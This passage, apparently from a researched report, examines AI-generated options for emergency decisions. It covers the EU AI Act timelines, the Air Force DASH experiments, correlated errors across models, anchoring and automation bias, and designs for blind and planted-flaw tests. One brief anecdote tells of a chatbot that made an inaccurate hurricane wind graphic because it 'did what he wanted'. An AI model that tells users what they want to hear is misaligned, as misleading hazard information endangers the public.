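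These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date covers the uses in Annex III, including dispatch, and the second covers AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate. An emergency service that buys dispatch software today has just over a year before the oversight rules apply to it, and will probably still be using the software when they do.

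SAPEA found that many tools now in pilots or in use do not fully meet the Act's standards for high-risk systems. Developers do not consistently build in human approval or test whether it works under stress.

### Oversight when there are 90 seconds

Officials often describe human control as a matter of who gives the order. At a May 2026 panel in the United Arab Emirates, reported in Khaleej Times's *'People make the call'* (2026), the director of the country's National Operations Center said response teams often had just 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones. He would let AI filter risks and handle routine disruptions, but insisted that people make high-consequence decisions. Ukraine's ambassador, a former deputy defence minister, said "the person who presses the button" is responsible if a system recommends a wrong decision.

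That rule is clear, but it can make someone responsible for a decision they had no way to judge. SAPEA distinguishes systems that need a person's approval before acting from systems that act within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. A person who approves has real control only if they can understand and question the advice, and a person who watches has it only if they notice when something is wrong. The tunnel operator can't be sure of doing either in 90 seconds, which is too short even to read two plans.

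Whether he has any real control depends on what he can check in the time left. Suppose the software recommends keeping one entrance open because cars are trapped behind it. He can check the camera to see whether they are there. If it recommends reversing the fans because of an airflow calculation, he has nothing to check it against, so both approving and refusing would be guesses.

The UAE panel heard of a case in which brief human control may have mattered. Operators tracking incoming threats had to delay an interception because there were civilians below. They could do so because they knew where the civilians were and that their presence counted against firing. The account comes from a panel discussion and gives few details, so it doesn't show how often operators can make such a delay.

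The organisation has to check advice in advance if nobody will have time to check it during a crisis. Tunnel engineers can test when reversing the fans helps, and the manager can then write that instruction and its trigger into the protocol. The operator still carries it out, but the manager who approved it is responsible for whether it was right. If the engineers can't establish when reversing the fans helps, the software should not recommend it. The ambassador made a related point when he said that countries must integrate AI before a crisis because there is no time to test systems during one.

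The organisation also has to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. He may be on the phone, or stuck between two bad options. If the system waits for his approval, the entrances stay open while smoke fills the tunnel. If it closes them unless he objects, it will sometimes stop traffic for a false alarm, but he can reopen them a minute later. Acting by default makes sense for the entrances, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, but not for an order that sends residents onto a road, since nobody can call them back quickly once they have left.

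If software acts by default, its limits should be written down, with the reason for each one and the name of whoever approved them. Investigators can then separate the operator's mistakes from the manager's. Otherwise, the operator is likely to be blamed for both. A log should also record what the software recommended, what information the operator could see and how many seconds he had.

SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much control is adequate for different uses of AI in crisis management, so each organisation has to find out for itself. This is easy to test for 90-second decisions, because an operator can work through 20 simulated alarms in an afternoon, with a few wrong recommendations planted among them as in the team exercises. If he approves the wrong recommendations about as often as the right ones, asking for his approval adds no protection, and the manager should change the screen,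 the training or the software's powers before the next real fire.

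## Whether the AI's options are workable and really different

Three AI proposals are more useful to a crisis team than one only if at least one of them would work and they don't all fail for the same reason. The US Air Force has run the main tests of whether machine-generated options work. To study whether AI answers really differ, researchers have mostly used quizzes and writing prompts, which are very unlike emergencies.

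### What the Air Force found in 2025

The Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and an Air Force team built planning tools at short notice. Battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then worked through simulated combat problems.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), by Deb Henley of the Air Force's public affairs service, describes the first experiment. The battle managers handled one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh, and the Air Force reported that the software's error rate was similar to people's. However, the battle managers always used the software second, so practice may explain part of the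 gain.

The task in DASH-2, held that July, was to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that, according to Major General Robert Claude, the AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. He also said that not all the AI options were workable and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day.

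The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more positive and puts the software's accuracy on a par with human performance. Henley reports that in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, because people also propose things that don't work. But neither gives the human error rate, so "on a par" could mean high or low accuracy.

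The AI's speed also matters less when someone has to check the results. If 70 percent of ten options are workable, three are not, and the team doesn't know which. At two minutes each, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the operators needed to write three options of their own. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem, which is too many to check by hand during a battle or a flood.

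DASH-3, in September 2025, came closest to a crisis team's work because the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to other bases or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the options that people wrote. The people took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

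### How far to trust the 97 percent

The 97 percent figure is for the best system from seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, while the human figure is for typical performance. It would be fairer to compare the best system with the best human team, or the average system with the average human team. A city buying software could expect 97 percent only if it knew in advance which product would perform best.

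The Air Force evaluated the options itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither that report nor the official release names the scorers, defines a viable option, or says whether the scorers knew which options came from a machine. The Air Force called the figures initial results and does not appear to have published a full paper. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many options each percentage is based on or how often two scorers agreed.

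The conditions were also hard on the human operators. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers kept the operators under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents, with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. Ohlund said people often forgot or misremembered the new information.

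The software had the same briefing, but the company that scored 97 percent had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its system could use. An emergency office in the first hour of a chemical leak is unlikely to have anyone free to do that. Its situation report may misspell a street, give two different times for the same event and list a shelter that closed last year.

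The unfamiliar tasks make DASH-3 weaker evidence on whether AI plans better than experts, but more relevant to crisis teams, since a mayor facing her first chemical leak is also outside her normal training. It is fairly good evidence that purpose-built software with clean data can write workable options faster than people who are new to the problem. We can infer much less from it about an ordinary chatbot given a pasted situation report.

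Weather is another gap, and it matters for floods and wildfires, which depend on the weather throughout. Bad weather had led a tool into error in DASH-2, but the simulation could not fully include it, so in DASH-3 people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus, while SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes it as a key focus. Either way, the improvement between the two experiments doesn't show that the developers had fixed this kind of error.

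Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But one of the battle managers, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

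Later experiments have not yet filled these gaps. After one in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that decisions were again much faster but the data analysis was still under way. A battle manager at the experiment said the tool let his team finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. He called the options accurate, but the article does not include the share that were workable.

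### Evidence from civil emergencies

Evidence from civil crises is thinner, and the most careful study is about cyberattacks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, built a planner that generates several candidate actions and tries to filter out the bad ones. They count an action as hallucinated if it doesn't bring recovery closer, even if it sounds sensible.

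The planner reads the system's logs and looks up current information about the threat. It then proposes three actions, such as disconnecting a server or copying its hard drive as evidence. For each action, the same language model simulates the rest of the recovery three times, until it predicts that the attack is contained, the attacker is out and services are running again. The planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery and repeats the process for the next step. The operator therefore receives a single plan and doesn't get to choose among three strategies.

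Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 recorded incidents and compared its actions with a correct response to each. The filter cut the share of ineffective actions from 15.9 to 8.4 percent and the share of failed recoveries from 7.8 to 3 percent. Gemini 2.5 did best of the three much larger general models tested, with 11.1 percent of its actions ineffective. Newer models have since replaced all three.

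The filter removes about half of the useless actions, but a 12-step plan would still contain one on average. It also has the same weakness as DisasterResponseGPT because the model evaluates its own proposals. If the model misclassifies the attacker's traffic as a routine backup, all three candidates may leave that traffic alone, and the simulations may still end in a full recovery.

The results hint at such a problem. Hammar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance that every candidate is hallucinated, treating the candidates as independent draws. This limit falls very quickly as the planner adds candidates. The measured error rate stayed below the limit but fell much more slowly, roughly in a straight line. The researchers attribute the slower fall to the small number of simulations they ran per action because of their hardware. A misreading shared by all the candidates could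 have a similar effect, and more simulations would not fix it. The researchers advise people to check most actions before carrying them out, and leave trials with security staff to future work.

The inaccurate graphic of Hurricane Isaias's winds shows what can happen when AI output isn't filtered. The county emergency manager in Alabama wanted local partners to focus on the risk to their county, so he asked a chatbot for help. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about it from a meteorologist and told Grist that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". The story is second-hand and concerns a public information graphic, not a response option, so it doesn't show how often AI strategies fail. But a strategy can go wrong in the same way, by giving the leader what he asked for while relying on a hazard map that no forecaster has seen.

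Software can handle missing facts more safely by leaving blanks than by inventing details. When EM1's system rewrote a New Mexico county's flood warning for Grist, it left bracketed blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the official source of updates, which the original message had not given. A team that asks for strategies should tell the model to do the same for anything missing from the situation report, because a duty officer can see and fill a blank but may not notice that a street name is invented.

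### When three options are one option reworded

Suppose the duty officer asks a chatbot for three ways to clear the housing estate before the wildfire arrives. It proposes sending everyone out by car at once, sending them out in two waves, or collecting them by bus from the school. The plans have different names, timetables and vehicles, but they all use the south road, so none of them will work if an overturned lorry blocks it.

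Language models tend to produce options that are too similar because they write them all from the same situation report, usually in one reply, so each new option builds on the ones before it. Asking a second company's model may help less than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the responses of more than 70 language models to open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often produced very similar responses, sometimes sharing long passages word for word.

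In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of this similarity is a fault in the models. The original study judged similarity against responses to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard, and Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the measured similarity to this. Some similarity remained under their stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, but they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

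A crisis team needs to know whether its plans would fail under the same conditions, and similar wording is a poor guide to that. Two sound evacuation plans should both mention warnings, shelters and people who can't leave without help. Research on models' errors is more directly relevant.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 percent of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. A city that buys two better models may therefore see fewer mistakes, but the second model may be no better at catching those the first still makes.

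*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows how this affects voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so the correct answer was nearly always among their answers, but counting votes was a poor way to find it.

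In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a GPT model and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions and confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. All four missed the same six questions. With so few shared errors, some of the overlap could be chance, and badly written questions may have caused part of it.

These studies used questions with one right answer, while an evacuation has several reasonable ones, so they don't show how often AI strategies share a fatal assumption. But they give a team good reason not to treat agreement between two chatbots as confirmation. A second model is more useful for finding points of disagreement, which somebody can then check with the police or the forecaster.

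### What a shared assumption does to the odds

Suppose each of the three options has a 0.2 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than one in a hundred. Now suppose that half of each option's risk comes from one shared assumption, such as the south road staying open, which has a 0.1 chance of being false. If it is false, all three options fail. If it is true, each option can still fail for its own reasons, with probability *r*. The total risk for each option is still 0.2, so

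0.1 + 0.9 × *r* = 0.2, which gives *r* ≈ 0.111.

The chance that all three fail is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101.

That is about one in ten, nearly 13 times the first figure, although no single option has become any riskier. Asking for more options of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of options | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
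| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.100 |

If all the options share the assumption, the chance that they all fail can never fall below 0.1, however many the chatbot writes. Replacing one of the three with an option that doesn't need the road reduces that chance far more than adding options that do. If the new option also has a 0.2 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail drops from 0.101 to 0.022. Even if the new option is twice as likely to fail as the one it replaces, the chance is only 0.044. A team choosing a fallback should therefore be willing to keep a weaker option that depends on something else, even though a ranking by merit alone would probably put it last.

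These figures give the chance that the list contains nothing workable. The team orders only one option, and that option still has a 0.2 chance of failing. The others protect people only if the team learns of the failure while it can still switch. Once 300 cars are queuing on the south road, it may be too late to use another route.

### A quick test for shared assumptions

The duty officer can look for shared assumptions without estimating any probabilities. She writes down what each option needs to be true and marks what recurs. Here she has added a fourth option, gathering people on the estate's sports field:

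| What has to be true | All by car | Two waves | Buses | Sports field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The south road stays open | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The fire takes at least 90 minutes to arrive | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Phone alerts reach the residents | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Enough bus drivers are on duty | | | ✓ | |
| The field is large enough to keep people clear of the heat | | | | ✓ |

The table shows that the first three options are one strategy with three timetables. It makes sense to call the police about the south road before calling the bus company, because three options depend on the road and only one depends on the buses. The phone alerts matter most because all four options depend on them, so she might send a police car with a loudspeaker whichever option she chooses.

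She can then ask the chatbot for an option that would still work with the south road closed and the phone network down. Schaeffer and colleagues' result on prompting gives some reason to expect that a specific request like this will produce more variety than asking for "three different strategies". She then puts the new option through the same test, since it may depend on a bridge that nobody has inspected.

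The chatbot can also draft the table, but it may leave out the same assumption it missed when it wrote the options. People on the call should each add one condition before they read the chatbot's list. They should also word the conditions precisely, because "the roads are clear" would appear in almost any evacuation plan and hide that one plan uses a different road. With four options and a handful of conditions, this should take only a few of the duty officer's 20 minutes.

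### A blind test in civil exercises

Blind scoring of AI and human options in civil exercises would answer most of the open questions. An emergency team and an AI system would each receive the same situation report, with its normal gaps and errors, and write three options before a deadline. The AI should be the ordinary chatbot that local offices use. Someone other than the scorers would then rewrite all the options in one short format, so that the scorers could not recognise the chatbot's style.

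The panel needs people who know what makes a plan fail, such as a fire officer, a transport manager and a nurse who has moved patients. Each would score the options independently, using criteria fixed beforehand. The organisers should publish how often the scorers agreed and the results for every AI system they tested. The test should include some scenarios that the human team knows well and some that it doesn't.

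The exercise would also test whether the options really differ. Beforehand, the organisers would write down several hidden facts, such as a closed road or a shelter without power, and work out which options each fact defeats. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. The organisers could adapt this by measuring how often two options fail for the same reason, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them fails. If that share were much higher for the AI's options than for the human team's, the AI would be offering less choice than the length of its list suggests.

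To reliably detect a difference between 80 and 60 percent workable options, such a test would need about 80 options from each source, or 27 exercises with three options from each. It would probably need more, because options for the same scenario tend to fail together. A national agency could pool the results of exercises that towns already hold. It could also reuse situation reports from real emergencies, provided that nobody has published an account of what happened. Otherwise, the outcome may be in the model's training data.

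## How an AI proposal pulls decision makers towards it

A flawed AI proposal does no harm if the team sees the flaw and orders something else. Teams may fail to do this even when they have all the information they need, because a proposal they have already read affects what evidence they look for and what other options they think of.

### Four ways a proposal can pull

A team that anchors on a proposal to evacuate 500 people, as in the earlier ammonia example, may still realise that the figure is too low. It raises the figure to 700, then 1,000, and stops as soon as the number no longer looks clearly wrong, although the gas forecast supports 3,000. If the chatbot had proposed 5,000, the same team would have worked downwards and stopped at a number above 1,000. Psychologists call this insufficient adjustment, and it can happen even when people don't trust the source of the number.

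The proposal can also narrow the search for evidence. If it is to evacuate people by the south road, the team will ring the police to ask whether that road is open. If it is open, the plan seems confirmed, although nobody has asked whether the gas will drift across that road or whether the north road would be quicker.

A complete plan on the screen can also make the work look finished, so people stop before they think of other options, such as keeping residents indoors. This is hard to spot afterwards because the log doesn't include options that nobody thought of.

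Deference to the software is different because it depends on where the proposal came from. An officer gives up her own judgement because she assumes the software draws on more data, or that following its proposal will be easier to defend later.

### Measuring the pull

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

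Suppose a team first decides to evacuate 2,000 people, then reads the proposal to move 500 and finally orders 1,400 to leave. The weight of advice is

(1,400 − 2,000) / (500 − 2,000) = 0.4.

The team has moved 40 percent of the way towards the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means the team ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the advice completely. If the advice matches the team's first figure, there is no distance to move, so the formula doesn't apply.

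A weight above zero is not evidence of bias. If the team and the model were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, averaging their estimates would be the best policy on average. The team in the example went wrong because the forecast supported 3,000 and the advice moved the team further from that figure.

When people choose between options, researchers use the switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. They can calculate it over all decisions or only over those where the person's first choice differed from the AI's. If a team initially disagrees with the AI in 10 of 20 exercises and changes its mind in six of those 10, its switch rate is 30 percent by the first method and 60 percent by the second.

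Neither figure shows whether the team was right to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and argues that researchers also need to record who was right before the advice arrived. The table shows the cases where the team and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

| First choice | AI's advice | If the team switches | If it keeps its choice |
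|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | It has used good advice | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | It has rejected bad advice |

The weight of advice and the switch rate both require a first judgement, and 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for one before showing them the advice. A crisis team that opens the chatbot before discussing the problem has no first judgement to record, so researchers have to compare different teams. They could give some teams a proposal to evacuate 500 people and others a proposal to evacuate 3,000. If the teams then evacuated 1,000 and 2,000 people on average, a gap of 2,500 between the proposals would have produced a gap of 1,000 between the orders, again a pull of 0.4. Researchers could also compare people who see a proposal with people who see none, as aviation researchers did in the early 1990s.

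### A poor route shown early

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with a computer's help. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. With the sketching version, pilots built a route point by point and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. The on-request version could also find a route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both features and suggested a route as soon as the case began. All three offered the same weather data. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers.

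The pilots worked through four cases. The researchers chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. It routed the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, when a route to the west was better. The computer had treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted the gap between the storms as clear.

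One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the poor eastern route, compared with three with the on-request version and four with the automatic one. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. But with groups of ten, the difference between one pilot and four is weak evidence that the design affected the choice. If it made no difference whether pilots had the sketching or the automatic version, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30 percent of the time.

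The pilots' behaviour before choosing is more informative. Those with the automatic version considered alternatives to its suggestion. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched. But several of them plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

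Layton and colleagues therefore object to calling the result overreliance, because they find the label too shallow to explain what happened. The computer's route had become the default, so a single fault was enough to rule out the other route. A crisis team can make the same mistake by rejecting its own plan because the shelter is small, then ordering the AI's plan without checking the size of its shelter.

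The first case shows how a proposal can stop people from noticing a risk. A line of storms blocked the route from Portland towards Chicago, and all 30 pilots went north around it. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose that path, and six stayed farther north. To sketch a route, they had to zoom in and decide where to turn back towards the destination. Up close, they saw how near the shorter path came to the storms, which prompted them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots judged the finished route on a national map, so they weren't prompted to ask this.

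Both paths were reasonable, so this was a difference in caution, not a mistake. The researchers had not expected this case to make the sketchers more cautious. They admitted that they themselves had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty, just as the pilots with the automatic version had.

Good suggestions helped pilots choose better routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 took the better northern route. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot who sketched went east around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route needed. The fourth case had few possible routes, and the software made no clear difference to what pilots chose. A proposal may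 therefore influence people most when there are too many options to search through themselves, as is often true in a crisis.

The pilots averaged 9,300 hours on commercial aircraft, and the researchers found no apparent link between experience and performance. This is a warning for organisations that rely on an experienced person to catch the machine's errors. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes this arrangement as the typical "safety valve". But the experiment was too small to show that experience gives no protection.

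### What time pressure changes

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested whether people follow software more when they are short of time. In the study, 129 members of the public judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw what a simulated face recognition system had decided, and answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

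Participants changed their decision after the advice on 17.7 percent of trials under high pressure, 17.0 percent under medium pressure and 14.8 percent under low pressure. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.3 percent before the advice to 78.9 percent after it, with the largest gain under high pressure. The software was much better at the task than they were, so relying on it more was not an error, and they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it every time.

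It is less clear that the pressure made people more willing to follow the software. Hua and colleagues point out that people also made more mistakes under pressure, so they disagreed with the software more often and had more occasions to switch. The published averages imply that first answers were wrong on about 37 percent of trials under high pressure and 32 percent under low pressure. Under both conditions, people changed their decisions on a little under half that many trials. On this rough calculation, time pressure mostly made people wrong more often and hardly changed how readily they switched.

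The results for wrong advice are harder to interpret. When the system gave wrong advice, some participants gave up a correct answer to follow it. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44 percent of its starting level under high pressure, 45 percent under medium pressure and 31 percent under low pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two mistakes at each level of pressure. The study therefore does not show whether people accept more bad advice when they are hurried.

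Participants switched to the software's answer far more often when they were unsure of their first answer. Those who had been guessing switched on 30 percent of trials when the software was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been definite switched on 6.7 percent in both cases. Participants seem to have responded much more to their own doubt than to the quality of the advice. If crisis teams do the same, AI proposals will influence them most on the questions they know least about, where they are also least able to find a mistake.

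Matching faces differs from choosing a strategy in two relevant ways. Participants could take as long as they liked, while a duty officer has a deadline. The officer can also look at the map again, but participants could no longer see the photographs, so they could not check the software's answer against them. Hua and colleagues had earlier run a version with easier faces and found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

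Raees and Papangelis also report that people overrely on AI less when a right answer is clearly worth the effort of checking, which should help when lives are at stake. But they found that people rely on AI more when they lack expertise, especially if the task is complex, as it is for a mayor handling her first chemical leak.

### Whether several options weaken the pull

Showing three proposals instead of one should help decision makers who would not think of alternatives themselves, but the Cheyenne case suggests that this is not enough. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version had considered more than one direction, and four still chose the computer's poor route. In the simulated battle described earlier, accuracy still fell sharply when the advice was wrong, even with a list of the top three choices.

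A list of options can also act as a single anchor. If three options propose moving 400, 500 and 600 people, the team may treat them as independent estimates that roughly agree, even though one model produced all three from the same situation report. If the true figure is 3,000, it then seems even more extreme than it would beside a single proposal for 500.

The order in which people read things also matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Half read an AI summary of customer opinion before a set of customer reviews, and the others read the reviews first. All participants rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings.

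An AI summary moved people's opinion about 0.9 points towards its verdict when they read it first, but only 0.4 points when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, even if they had read the summary first.

People also underestimated how much the AI summary influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews in over a quarter of cases. Scepticism about AI therefore did not fully protect them, which fits anchoring better than deference as an explanation.

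The products were ordinary, and participants imagined buying them for a friend. The researchers had also rewritten real summaries to reverse their verdicts, which made them more one-sided than the summaries Amazon normally shows. Still, a crisis team faces a similar arrangement when an AI proposal appears above the crews' own reports. The experiment gives some reason to expect that the proposal will influence the team more there than it would below the reports, and that a clear report from the scene can still correct this influence if somebody reads it.

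Order can interact with wording when time is very short. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, had people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble worth the same on average. For example, someone who started with 60 yuan could accept a fixed amount or take a 25 percent chance of keeping all 60. The researchers described the fixed amount either as keeping 15 yuan or as losing 45, which are the same outcome.

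Time pressure made people look at less of the information and follow the wording more. They chose the sure outcome when it was worded as a gain and gambled when it was worded as a loss. With losses, people under pressure gambled more if the sure loss came second. A team might therefore react differently to a plan that "saves 15 homes" than to one that "loses 45", depending on the plan's place in the list. These experiments did not involve AI, and the 26 students analysed in the first one had one second to choose in the hurried trials, so the effect may be much weaker in a decision that takes 20 minutes.

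A weak option can also make a similar one look better, which consumer researchers call the decoy effect. Suppose the duty officer is comparing these plans for the housing estate:

| Option | Time to clear the estate | Police officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buses from the school | 90 minutes | 20 |
| Everyone by car at once | 60 minutes | 35 |
| By car in two waves | 70 minutes | 40 |

Buses are slower than a single departure but need fewer officers, so the first two plans involve a trade-off. The two-wave plan is slower than the single departure and needs more officers, so it should not affect the choice. But the officer can easily see that the single departure is better than the two-wave plan, and this can make the single departure seem better than the buses too.

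A language model can produce decoys without anyone intending it, because it tends to write variations on its main idea. The dominance test described earlier would remove the two-wave plan from the list, but it would not undo the impression the plan had left on someone who had already read it. Most research on decoys concerns individual shoppers, so we can only guess how large the effect is on a crisis team.

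A second opinion has a better chance of weakening the pull, because it may disagree with the first. Raees and Papangelis count second opinions among the few measures that improve how well people use AI advice. They also note that it can matter whether people ask for the second opinion themselves. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a fire officer who has not seen the first proposal is more likely than a second chatbot to add something new.

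### What may change in a team

The pilots in the flight-planning study worked alone, as did the participants in the face-matching and product-judging studies. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, many of them recruited online. Any account of how AI proposals affect a crisis team is therefore partly inferred from studies of people working alone.

A team could weaken the pull because its members know different things. Suppose each of four people has a 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw in the AI's plan. If they look for it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

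1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

The team is then far safer than any one member. But the calculation fails if all four have read the same proposal on a shared screen and then ask the same questions about it. In the worst case, they all notice the flaw or all miss it, and the chance stays at 30 percent.

Someone working alone who notices a flaw can simply choose another option, but a team member also has to persuade the others, who may already have started work on the plan. The Tupolev's copilot failed to persuade the rest of the crew above Überlingen.

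A team may even strengthen the pull of an AI proposal. If the leader says early on that the AI's first option looks sensible, the others have a second reason to go along with it, and each may take the others' silence as agreement. A planner may also paste the proposal into a briefing without saying where it came from. The leader then thinks she is relying on the planner's judgement, while the planner expects her to check the AI's. In the US Army exercise described earlier, groups with decision aids, rather than individuals, tended to recommend risky courses of action. Those aids did not write proposals as a chatbot does, but the result is a reason not to assume that a group will correct a machine's errors.

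### A test with planted flaws

An experiment with real crisis teams could test whether they favour the option an AI lists first. Each team would receive a situation report and a list of three AI-generated options, one with a serious flaw that the report reveals, such as a shelter without power. The organisers would randomly place the flawed option first, second or third and keep its wording the same. If teams chose it more often when it came first, the difference would measure the effect of listing it first.

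Some teams should get the flawed option on its own, which would show whether a list helps. Others should write their own options without AI, because teams may make the same mistake unaided. Members of similar teams should work through the material alone, so that the organisers can tell whether discussion weakens or strengthens the pull. As in the rehearsals described earlier, several lists should contain no planted flaw.

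The organisers could also separate the mechanisms. To test for deference, they could tell half the teams that the options came from planners in another county. If those teams chose the flawed option less often, deference to the AI would explain part of the pull. Recordings of the discussions would show whether teams looked for evidence against the AI's option as well as for it, how many options of their own they raised, and whether anyone noticed the flaw and was overruled.

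Such a test needs many teams. If teams chose the flawed option 40 percent of the time when it came first and 20 percent when it came last, the organisers would need about 80 decisions at each rank to detect the difference reliably. For three ranks, that is roughly 240 decisions, or 60 teams working through four scenarios each. They would probably need more, because decisions by the same team tend to be similar.

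Most of the teams should see the list before anyone asks for their own view. Asking first would let the organisers calculate a switch rate, but stating a view may make people harder to sway. The organisers could then underestimate the pull on a team that opens the chatbot as soon as the alarm sounds.

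## Which safeguards reduce that pull, and what they cost in time

A team can reduce the pull of an AI proposal by changing when people see it, what appears beside it, or what they have to do before acting on it. All of these take time or attention, and a safeguard that uses up the time available to decide does more harm than good. In most of the trials, people worked alone on exercises with no lives at stake, so applying the results to a crisis team involves some guesswork.

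### Deciding before seeing the proposal

In an independent-first procedure, people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. On the duty officer's call about the wildfire, each person would write down which option they prefer, how many people it should move, and why. Meanwhile, a colleague could run the chatbot with its answer off the shared screen, so the team would lose little time. Everyone would then read the proposals and say what, if anything, had changed their mind.

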